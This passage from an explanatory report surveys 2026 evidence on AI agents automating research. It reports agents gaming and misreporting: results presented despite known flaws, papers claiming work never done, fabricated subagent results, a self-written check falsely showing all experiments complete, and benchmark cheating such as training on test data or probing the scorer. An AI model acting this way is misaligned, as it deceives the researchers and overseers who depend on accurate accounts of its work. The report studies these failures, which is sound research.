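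In a test on one of the base models, removing the list of strategies lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6. The language model was the same throughout, so at least some of the missing points were due to the choice of approach and badly designed comparisons, not a lack of coding skill.

Agents do worse when they have to come up with a better method. *MLS-Bench* (2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent may change only one component of a machine-learning system and has to improve on strong human designs. In May, the best agents were far from matching those designs reliably, even when they could see the designs and had several chances to revise. Experts who reviewed the agents' methods found few new mechanisms, and those were often poorly justified.

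*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents started from the top method on the public leaderboard of ProteinGym, a protein benchmark, and the best agent improved slightly on that method. No human researchers attempted the task under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how difficult the improvement was.

### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 published studies from seven scientific fields into tasks. They gave agents the background and the unsolved problem but not the method or the findings. Eight agents, including one that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, attempted all 100 tasks, and the team sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 types.

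Engineering faults such as crashes and numerical errors made up 7.9% of the failures. This figure partly reflects how the team drew up its list of failure types, since only seven of the 45 are about engineering. If all types had been equally common, engineering would have accounted for 16% of the failures, so the average engineering type was about half as common as the average type overall. The counts would also normally leave out crashes that the agent fixed.

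In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw when it reviewed its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, it recognised that its baseline was broken, didn't make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline. The formula's $r$ doesn't include these flaws, because it counts only mistakes that the agent both notices and repairs.

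Another agent had to recover hidden quantities in six physics problems and was graded on its average score. It scored −12.1 on one problem, which brought the average down to −2.03. The agent wrote in its log that this was the problem to fix, made one attempt, and then spent its time on a problem where it had already beaten the reference. That work raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have raised it by 1.0.

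An AI judge labelled most of the runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, it agreed with them well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels that depend on judging how an agent reasoned, including the label for the most common failure. The exact figure of 82.5% may be wrong, but the error would have to be very large for unrepaired flaws to be rare.

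### Why a score makes engineering easy to train

Engineering has improved quickly partly because companies can train models on verifiable tasks. In a typical method, a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that scored above the average:

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over the attempts, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If four attempts to speed up the selector in the attention project make it 1, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast, the average is 1.5. Training then discourages the first two, leaves the third alone and encourages the fourth, without anyone having to explain what made the fourth better.

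When all four attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. A task therefore becomes useful for training once the model occasionally succeeds at it. This may help explain why progress on long tasks has been so fast. When agents can finish a ten-hour job one time in eight, companies can start training them on ten-hour jobs.

The attempts are also cheap. Rank and colleagues estimate that the chip time for one ten-hour run costs at most about $30, so a thousand runs would cost up to about $30,000, plus the cost of the agent's own model. A company with enough chips could do all thousand runs at once and have the scores the same day. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many such tasks in order to train models on records of agents working through them.

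*MLExpert* (2026) tested a model trained for machine-learning engineering on 12 tasks from MLS-Bench. Its score rose from 0.14 to 0.43 on a reinforcement-learning task, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Such training evidently carries over to some problems much better than to others.

The same method would be very expensive for research taste, because comparing four research questions would mean carrying out four research programmes. The company would also need a way to score them. Even replication is costly to grade. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a full evaluation on PaperBench costs about $832 with a language model as the judge. Original research has no list of requirements to check. The published comparisons that Wen and colleagues trained on avoid these problems, but only for choices between methods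 with the same goal.

Automatic scores have a drawback even for engineering. Training encourages anything that raises the score, so without checks it would teach agents to cheat. One of Fei and colleagues' physics tasks was to learn from examples how to solve a kind of equation. The instructions mentioned the exact solution in one case, so the agent submitted that formula and got an error of almost zero without ever opening the training data. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded the official model and submitted it as their own. A language model checks for both, and any run it catches gets the base model's score.

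### The goal was fixed in advance

The main objection to all this evidence is that the agents didn't choose their own goals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most tests of automated AI research ask an agent to improve a narrow metric. An agent can do that by hill-climbing, which means making a change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. It can't use hill-climbing to choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question, because there is no score until it has made those choices.

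How far this applies depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Fixed in advance | Left to the agent | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | The paper, its code and its data | Getting the code to run | Saturated |
| Anthropic's speed test | The code, the metric and the checks | How to make it faster | 52x (a person: 4x) |
| PostTrainBench | The model, the test and the time | The data and the training method | 39.0 (official models: 51.1) |
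| MLS-Bench | The component and the metric | A better method | Well short of human designs |
| PaperBench | The paper | All the code and the order of work | 26.6% in 2025 (people: 41.4%) |

None of these tasks involves choosing a research question, so the objection is right about the largest part of research taste.

The tasks still require judgement. An agent in PostTrainBench has to decide which data to collect, which method to try and when to give up on it, and the switching rates suggest that it loses points on these decisions. Agents most clearly beat people or score almost perfectly in the first two rows, where they have the least to decide. The comparison is rough because the human standards differ. Anthropic's speed test compares the model with one person's working day, while MLS-Bench compares it with methods that specialists developed and published.

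The objection also matters less for the two coding milestones than for the superhuman AI researcher. Tests with a fixed goal measure coding ability reasonably well, except for integrating new code into a company's large, messy systems. To test agents on research with no metric to optimize, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers.

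## Case studies of agents running whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues call their test a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. In the first two tests, the agents handled all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

### Peer review as an earlier test

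In early tests of agents on whole research projects, developers usually submitted the agents' papers to a conference. In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, went through anonymous review at an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the developer Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

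These were real achievements for 2025, but acceptance is a weak test of research ability. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also easily generate many papers with AI and report only the ones that are accepted. If a poor paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question better than an overworked reviewer could.

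### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, is about whether researchers can measure and control the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour, by changing the models' weights (the numbers they learn in training).

The second paper concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to rely on a property specific to this type of model.

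The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for its own model, further credit for AI chips, a computer with internet access, and five days, which the team later extended to six. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from several companies. They could delegate work to subagents and get reviews from three outside AI services and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

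People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, granted the sixth day, and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were almost unreadable. David Africa then graded the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen graded the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
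| Grader's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

### The TabPFN run, hour by hour

The agent began by reviewing the literature and considering six approaches, several of which involved looking for warning signs inside the model, such as changes in which examples it attends to. Nguyen found the early hypotheses reasonable and close to the ones his own team had started with.

The agent gave up its most ambitious target within 10 hours and had rejected all six approaches within 14. Its experiments used real tables, but it had created the changes in the data artificially, and the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. On the second day, 40 hours ahead of its own schedule, it committed to the negative result that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. It never changed its approach again, although it still had most of its time left.

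Small tests at this stage often reject good ideas. Suppose a new alarm really is better than the standard one on 65% of datasets. In a test on ten datasets, it will outperform the standard one on five or fewer about a quarter of the time. In a test on 100 datasets, it will do so on 50 or fewer well under 1% of the time. Both agents also tested their most ambitious idea first, so the ideas they were left with tended to be the least interesting.

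The engineering went well. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it.

The agent then sent a first draft to AI reviewers and began ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". After the first draft, repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding. The agent checked the statistics, as a careful researcher should, and found an error. It declared the work complete with three and a half hours left of the original five days. After the extension, it submitted a final draft two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still recommended a weak rejection, and 59% of the model credit was unspent.

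Nguyen's main objection was that the paper concluded from a few failed signals that no signal from inside the model could work, which he called "a huge leap". He said the signals it tried don't work in his experience either, so the agent had probably answered a narrow question correctly and then claimed far too much. The paper also offered an alarm based only on the model's outputs, but Nguyen thought it nearly duplicated published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

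### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five recurring failures. The first was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods, but after five hours it had some encouraging results from the first and abandoned the other two. It then chose five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and formality, and measured them mainly by counting words from a list. Africa pointed out that this measure might be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anyone has found a useful way to control its personality.

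The agent's own reviewer had noticed several of these problems and called the traits "hand-picked". But its serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. This led to the second failure, an uncreative response to criticism. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a stronger experiment. Africa observed in a progress report that the personas agent's hypotheses became less interesting each time it discarded one.

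The third failure was that the agents didn't backtrack far enough. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither started again with a new approach. They could have given the question to a subagent without showing it the failed attempts, but rarely did. The fourth failure was poor awareness of time and money. The personas agent used only just over a third of its model credit. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learn from the writing of people, who work far more slowly than an agent that can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

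The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions during a long run. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore, and only one used the paid review available to each.

Most of these are failures of judgement during the project. Coming up with research ideas was one of the agents' strengths, at least at the start, and the logs contain no sign that the agents hid or distorted results to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The personas agent produced a finding that interested Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained a model only on the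 style of such answers, and the wider bad behaviour did not appear.

### Other explanations for the rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. Both required original ideas, and agents might do much better on an incremental question. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days and budget for comparison. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing, so a good researcher might also have failed in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money unspent and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments more than to their number. This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't establish what score a person would have received.

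The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, but he left that comment out of the formal review. One member of the core team was also an author of the TabPFN paper. Graders in this position could easily reject a borderline paper. Bias is less likely to explain these scores, because the agents' own reviewers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. But the AI reviewers saw only two finished papers, both bad, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

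The team's views may also have influenced the design. The paper says some of them think an imminent runaway process of AI self-improvement is unlikely, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for their position on the subject. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published most of their records, though not those for the paper that was still private.

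A commenter on the essay also objected that the study measures the agent software as well as the model. Keeping a budget, remembering instructions and deciding when work is finished all depend partly on how the software manages the model. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. But the two papers were about equally bad, so the resets are unlikely to be the main cause.

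To test this explanation, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software for its own models. This time the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review of its draft. The agent improved by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it still ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result.

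It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. By the time it had a method worth testing on a larger scale, most of the money was gone.

The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone caused the poor results. But it covered only one paper, and the team alone judged the results to be similar, as it reports no score from the original authors. The team also spent less effort adapting Codex than OpenClaw. Two earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced even worse papers, so the set-up clearly matters and better software might still help.

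### What twelve coauthors predicted

Before the main runs, the team asked twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected. The coauthors knew how the test would work but not the research questions. The survey is therefore a small direct test of people's intuitions about which parts of research are hard for machines.

| Event | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
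| At least a weak accept from the authors | Median chance of 30% | Two rejections |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | In both runs |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | None, apart from the OpenClaw bug |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | None found |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Both papers too long |

The coauthors were right about judgement and too pessimistic about engineering. Seven of the twelve expected a lack of creativity or judgement to be the main cause if the agents failed, and only one named execution. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents got past every obstacle except the bug that the team had to fix. Experts had also underestimated AI in earlier forecasts for programming benchmarks.

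The survey is weak evidence. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, two rejections would happen about half the time, so the outcome is little evidence on whether 30% was too high. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, and their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

The engineering result is also easier to verify than the explanation for the failures. Anyone can see whether an experiment ran, but the coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they stuck to an early conclusion. Most of the coauthors had predicted problems with creativity and judgement, and the team admits it may have more readily noticed failures that it expected.

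### Fifteen open problems in science

A larger study from October 2026 includes newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all require only computation. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. About half are exploratory like this, with no single number to improve.

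The agents received the direction, the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions their work had to meet. They did not have to choose a question, so this is mainly a test of execution. There was no time limit. If an agent stopped before it judged its work complete, the software restarted it, for up to five rounds.

None of the 135 submissions, 15 from each of nine agents, met all the conditions. The table shows how many of each agent's submissions met every condition of a given kind. The last column uses a more lenient standard for the scientific conditions.

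| Agent | Integrity | Complete files and records | Scientist's standard | At least 90% of the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of strict marking, because a single missed condition fails a submission. 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Human scientists might also forget some of these, but none were tested. However, 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, so better record-keeping alone would not have been enough for them to pass.

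The integrity failures are more worrying. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 problems, although Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in its final papers. The difference may come from the tasks, the instruction in the shadow evaluations to double-check subagents, or how closely each team compared papers with records. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, so its lead over the other models is less certain than the finding that all nine models fell short.

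Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that it had met the requirements. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a checking program based on that schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its method did worse than the existing one on three new materials, then wrote the paper around that result instead of improving the method.

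These weaknesses are much the same as those in the shadow evaluations, but they appear in more models and more fields. More time doesn't seem to fix them, since a given agent's longer runs did not do noticeably better than its shorter ones.

### Letting the agent choose the question

In all these tests, people chose the research question. Another October study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), left that choice to the agent and reported every run in the final evaluation. Critics of earlier systems such as AI Scientist-v2 had complained that people chose the field and then selected the best outputs to show.

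Fujimura did 13 development runs, changing the instructions between them. In the first, with no field specified, the agent listed two ideas, chose an exact calculation for a classical probability problem, and finished within 12 minutes although it had three hours. When the field was computer science, one agent proposed 15 questions, seven of them about storage, caching and similar topics. The instructions had limited the agent's own work in these areas, and it had apparently mistaken those limits for important research problems.

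The agents' topics sometimes changed completely when one or two sentences in their instructions changed. When the instructions said that future AI research agents would read the papers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly about AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19 questions in one run). When the instructions suggested societal problems and open data, 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15 questions were about such problems, and it chose to study the monitoring of chemicals in drinking water. The runs weren't controlled comparisons, since Fujimura changed other instructions too. Still, if a hint about the readership changes an agent's topic so easily, the agent probably doesn't have strong views on what is worth studying.

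In the final system, the agent follows a more thorough process to choose its question. The agent first writes down the three most obvious questions, which then can't score highly for being unexpected. It lists recent technologies, looks for fields where they would make something newly possible, and writes at least 12 questions. It discards any whose answers follow from the definitions or that use a new technology for no good reason. A second model criticises the five best.

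In five consecutive runs, GPT-6.1 Sol went from choosing a question to a revised paper without research advice from people. All the experiments ran on a laptop. External AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard, which is below that of a main conference. The runs show that an agent can complete the whole process on a small scale, but they are weak evidence that the questions were good, because no human expert graded them and the external reviewers saw only the papers. Fujimura cites research showing that reviewers detect faults such as data leakage far better from the code and logs than from the paper alone. The first run was a pilot, which Fujimura decided to count after seeing the results of three later runs.

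### Projects with a score to climb

Agents have done far better on research problems that come with a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on a project at Anthropic about how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

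$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}}-s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the strong student's score after training with the method, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's score, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% by training on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap.

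Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about people's preferences between chat responses. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents had several advantages in this comparison. They could invent and combine methods, while the two people were adapting existing ones. They could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were effectively using the test data in their search. Agents also found tricks the researchers had not foreseen. In some runs, they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

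The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding data. A second idea transferred to mathematics but not to coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only that idea on Sonnet 4 and suspect that they had not extracted the model's preferences well. The failure is a reason for caution about small-scale results, but it doesn't settle whether other ideas would transfer.

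Wen and colleagues also suggest that if only results matter, trying a diverse set of ideas might make good research taste unnecessary. Their agents did much better when each was assigned a different starting direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few familiar approaches. Diversity can replace taste here because each training run takes less than two hours and ends in a score. In the TabPFN project, six more ideas would have helped only if the agent had tested them properly.

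A second Anthropic project, from August 2026, applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. It was scored on three to five benchmarks, and its total was zero if even one of them showed no improvement.

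For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The side effects are less clear. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by roughly 10 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged other abilities, but the samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of this size.

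Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw how it performed, so they couldn't improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per problem, so it is probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and machines.

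Their other comparison is more relevant to research taste. They started 30 runs from experienced researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well on these problems. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, although assigning directions had helped in the weak-to-strong project. The later agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, and either change might explain the difference.

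In both projects, people had already done the work that the shadow evaluations left to the agent. They had turned a vague concern into a problem with a numerical score and had tried to make sure the score was meaningful. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas.

In an early test on a production-grade model, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because the agent had been optimising for that audit, the gap in everyday behaviour could be larger than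 seven points.

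## Measurements from inside AI companies

Each case study covers a few projects at most. AI companies can also measure how well agents do the work their staff give them every day, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published such figures in 2026. These figures cover far more work than any case study, but the companies chose what to measure, and AI models often did the scoring.

### Who writes the code

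By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production. It may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Company leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

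The share of code lines written by AI measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. If a researcher on the attention project thought of the selector, worked out how it should choose tokens and had an agent write it, Claude would get credit for every line. A company could reach 100% on this measure while people still made all the research decisions.

Anthropic's figures for coding sessions are more informative about ability. The company sorted Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, and a Claude model judged each session. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. At the hardest level, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

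One of these sessions began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days of work.

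This problem was hard, but everyone could tell when it was solved because the jobs stopped crashing. "Open-ended" here means that nobody knows the solution in advance, which is a weaker condition than having to decide what would count as a solution. The success rate could also miss errors that nobody noticed. If an agent had made the silent indexing error in the attention project and the user had been pleased with the result, the judge would have had no correction to find. The mix of tasks also changes as staff learn what is worth handing over, so part of the 50-point rise could come from users choosing tasks better.

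### The next step after a detour

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement during research. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude to investigate questions such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, a step that sent the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

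Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time.

It would be easy to conclude that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, but the way Anthropic picked the moments rules this out, and the company itself says the comparison is not like for like. Suppose a model chooses a good step with probability $g$, regardless of what the researcher chose, and the judge tosses a coin whenever the two steps are equally good or equally bad. At moments where the researcher chose badly, the model wins whenever it chooses well and half the time when it doesn't:

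$$W_{\text{detour}}=g+\frac{1-g}{2}=\frac{1+g}{2}$$

If the researcher and the model both choose well 80% of the time, each wins half of all moments, but the model wins 90% of the detours. A model that chooses well only 40% of the time, half as often as the researcher, still wins 70% of the detours. The model's win rate on detours doesn't depend on the researcher's success rate, so it can't show which of the two is better.

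Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic included this set to check whether the judge simply favoured models, and the low figure suggests that it didn't. But this set is selected too, in the researcher's favour. In the example above, the equally good model would win only 40% of such moments.

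A fair comparison would need to know how often researchers go wrong. If $d$ is the share of moments at which they take a detour, the two results together give a rough overall win rate for the model:

$$W=0.64\,d+0.20\,(1-d)$$

| Share of moments that are detours | Model's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

On these figures, the model would do better than the researchers overall only if they made mistakes in more than two-thirds of their decisions. This calculation is crude because it leaves out choices that were neither strong nor mistaken. Anthropic also reports the 20% for its models combined, so Mythos Preview may have done somewhat better.

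Hindsight probably exaggerates the contrast between the two sets. The judge knew that the researcher's step had led off course in the first set and had worked in the second, but nobody had tried the model's step in either. This would raise the 64% and lower the 20%. The researchers were also already working with Claude, so they did not make the "human" choices alone.

The test is better suited to comparing models, because every model faced the same detours. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger. The test also measures judgement within a project much more than research taste, since somebody had already decided what to investigate.

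A model that is worse than a researcher overall could still be useful as a second opinion, because it often suggests a better step when the researcher is about to go wrong. But the researcher doesn't know when that is happening, and always following the model's advice would also mean giving up many good steps.

### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

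Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL5 requires an AI system to identify a problem, work out what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human help.

At AL4, a person still writes the prompt. In the attention project, an agent told to "build and test a selector for long documents" that did most of the work would count as leading the task, even though people had chosen the topic and the method. The share of work at AL4 could therefore rise to 100% without any AI system choosing a research question.

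The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. On a scale with only six levels, many tasks can sit just below a threshold and cross it together after a moderate improvement. The share can also grow because agents do additional work. If people do the same 100 tasks as before and agents lead 35 new ones that were previously not worth doing, agents lead 26% of the total without having taken over any of the original tasks. Whether this affected Anthropic's figure depends on how the index weights small tasks against large ones.

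Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. Without a standard method, a figure of 26% from another laboratory might mean something different. Figures that one company produced over time with the same method would be easier to compare, and Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly.

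### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. So the definition covers experimental engineering and parts of in-project judgement, but almost no research taste.

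An AI classifier reviewed the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

That figure covers only successful tasks, so agents must have completed an even smaller share of all such tasks without help. If 70% of the tasks succeeded and people helped with 55% of those, agents completed about 32% of all the tasks alone. Even if every task had succeeded, agents would have completed fewer than half without help.

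This seems low next to METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by early 2026, so it should complete most tasks of four to eight hours unaided. But the models are different, and the six months include older ones. Researchers may also step in before an agent can recover, or because they have changed their minds about what they want. Still, a gap in this direction is to be expected, since METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and researchers' requests often aren't.

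OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the success rates more reliable but probably removes much of the work that requires judgement. For example, the classifier can detect whether a script ran, but often not whether exploratory analysis produced anything useful.

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But running time is a poor measure of work done, because an agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours while doing little. Monitoring runs is one of the uses that grew notably.

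OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code was the largest category in January, and every category had grown by August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This fits the view that people make the large decisions themselves, though agents may still influence those decisions, because a decision takes few words. If a researcher asks an agent which of three methods to test and follows the answer, the agent has made an important choice in a few hundred tokens.

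Some of OpenAI's best evidence comes from changes in how its researchers seek help, and doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Daily posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers apparently found the agents' help good enough to ask their colleagues less often, at least about infrastructure.

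### Eight times the code

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Anthropic has published three that come closer, and they differ widely.

| What Anthropic measured or estimated | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI | 4 times as much (median) | March 2026 |
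| Speed of research, compared with having no AI | Faster, but not believed to be twice as fast | August 2026 |

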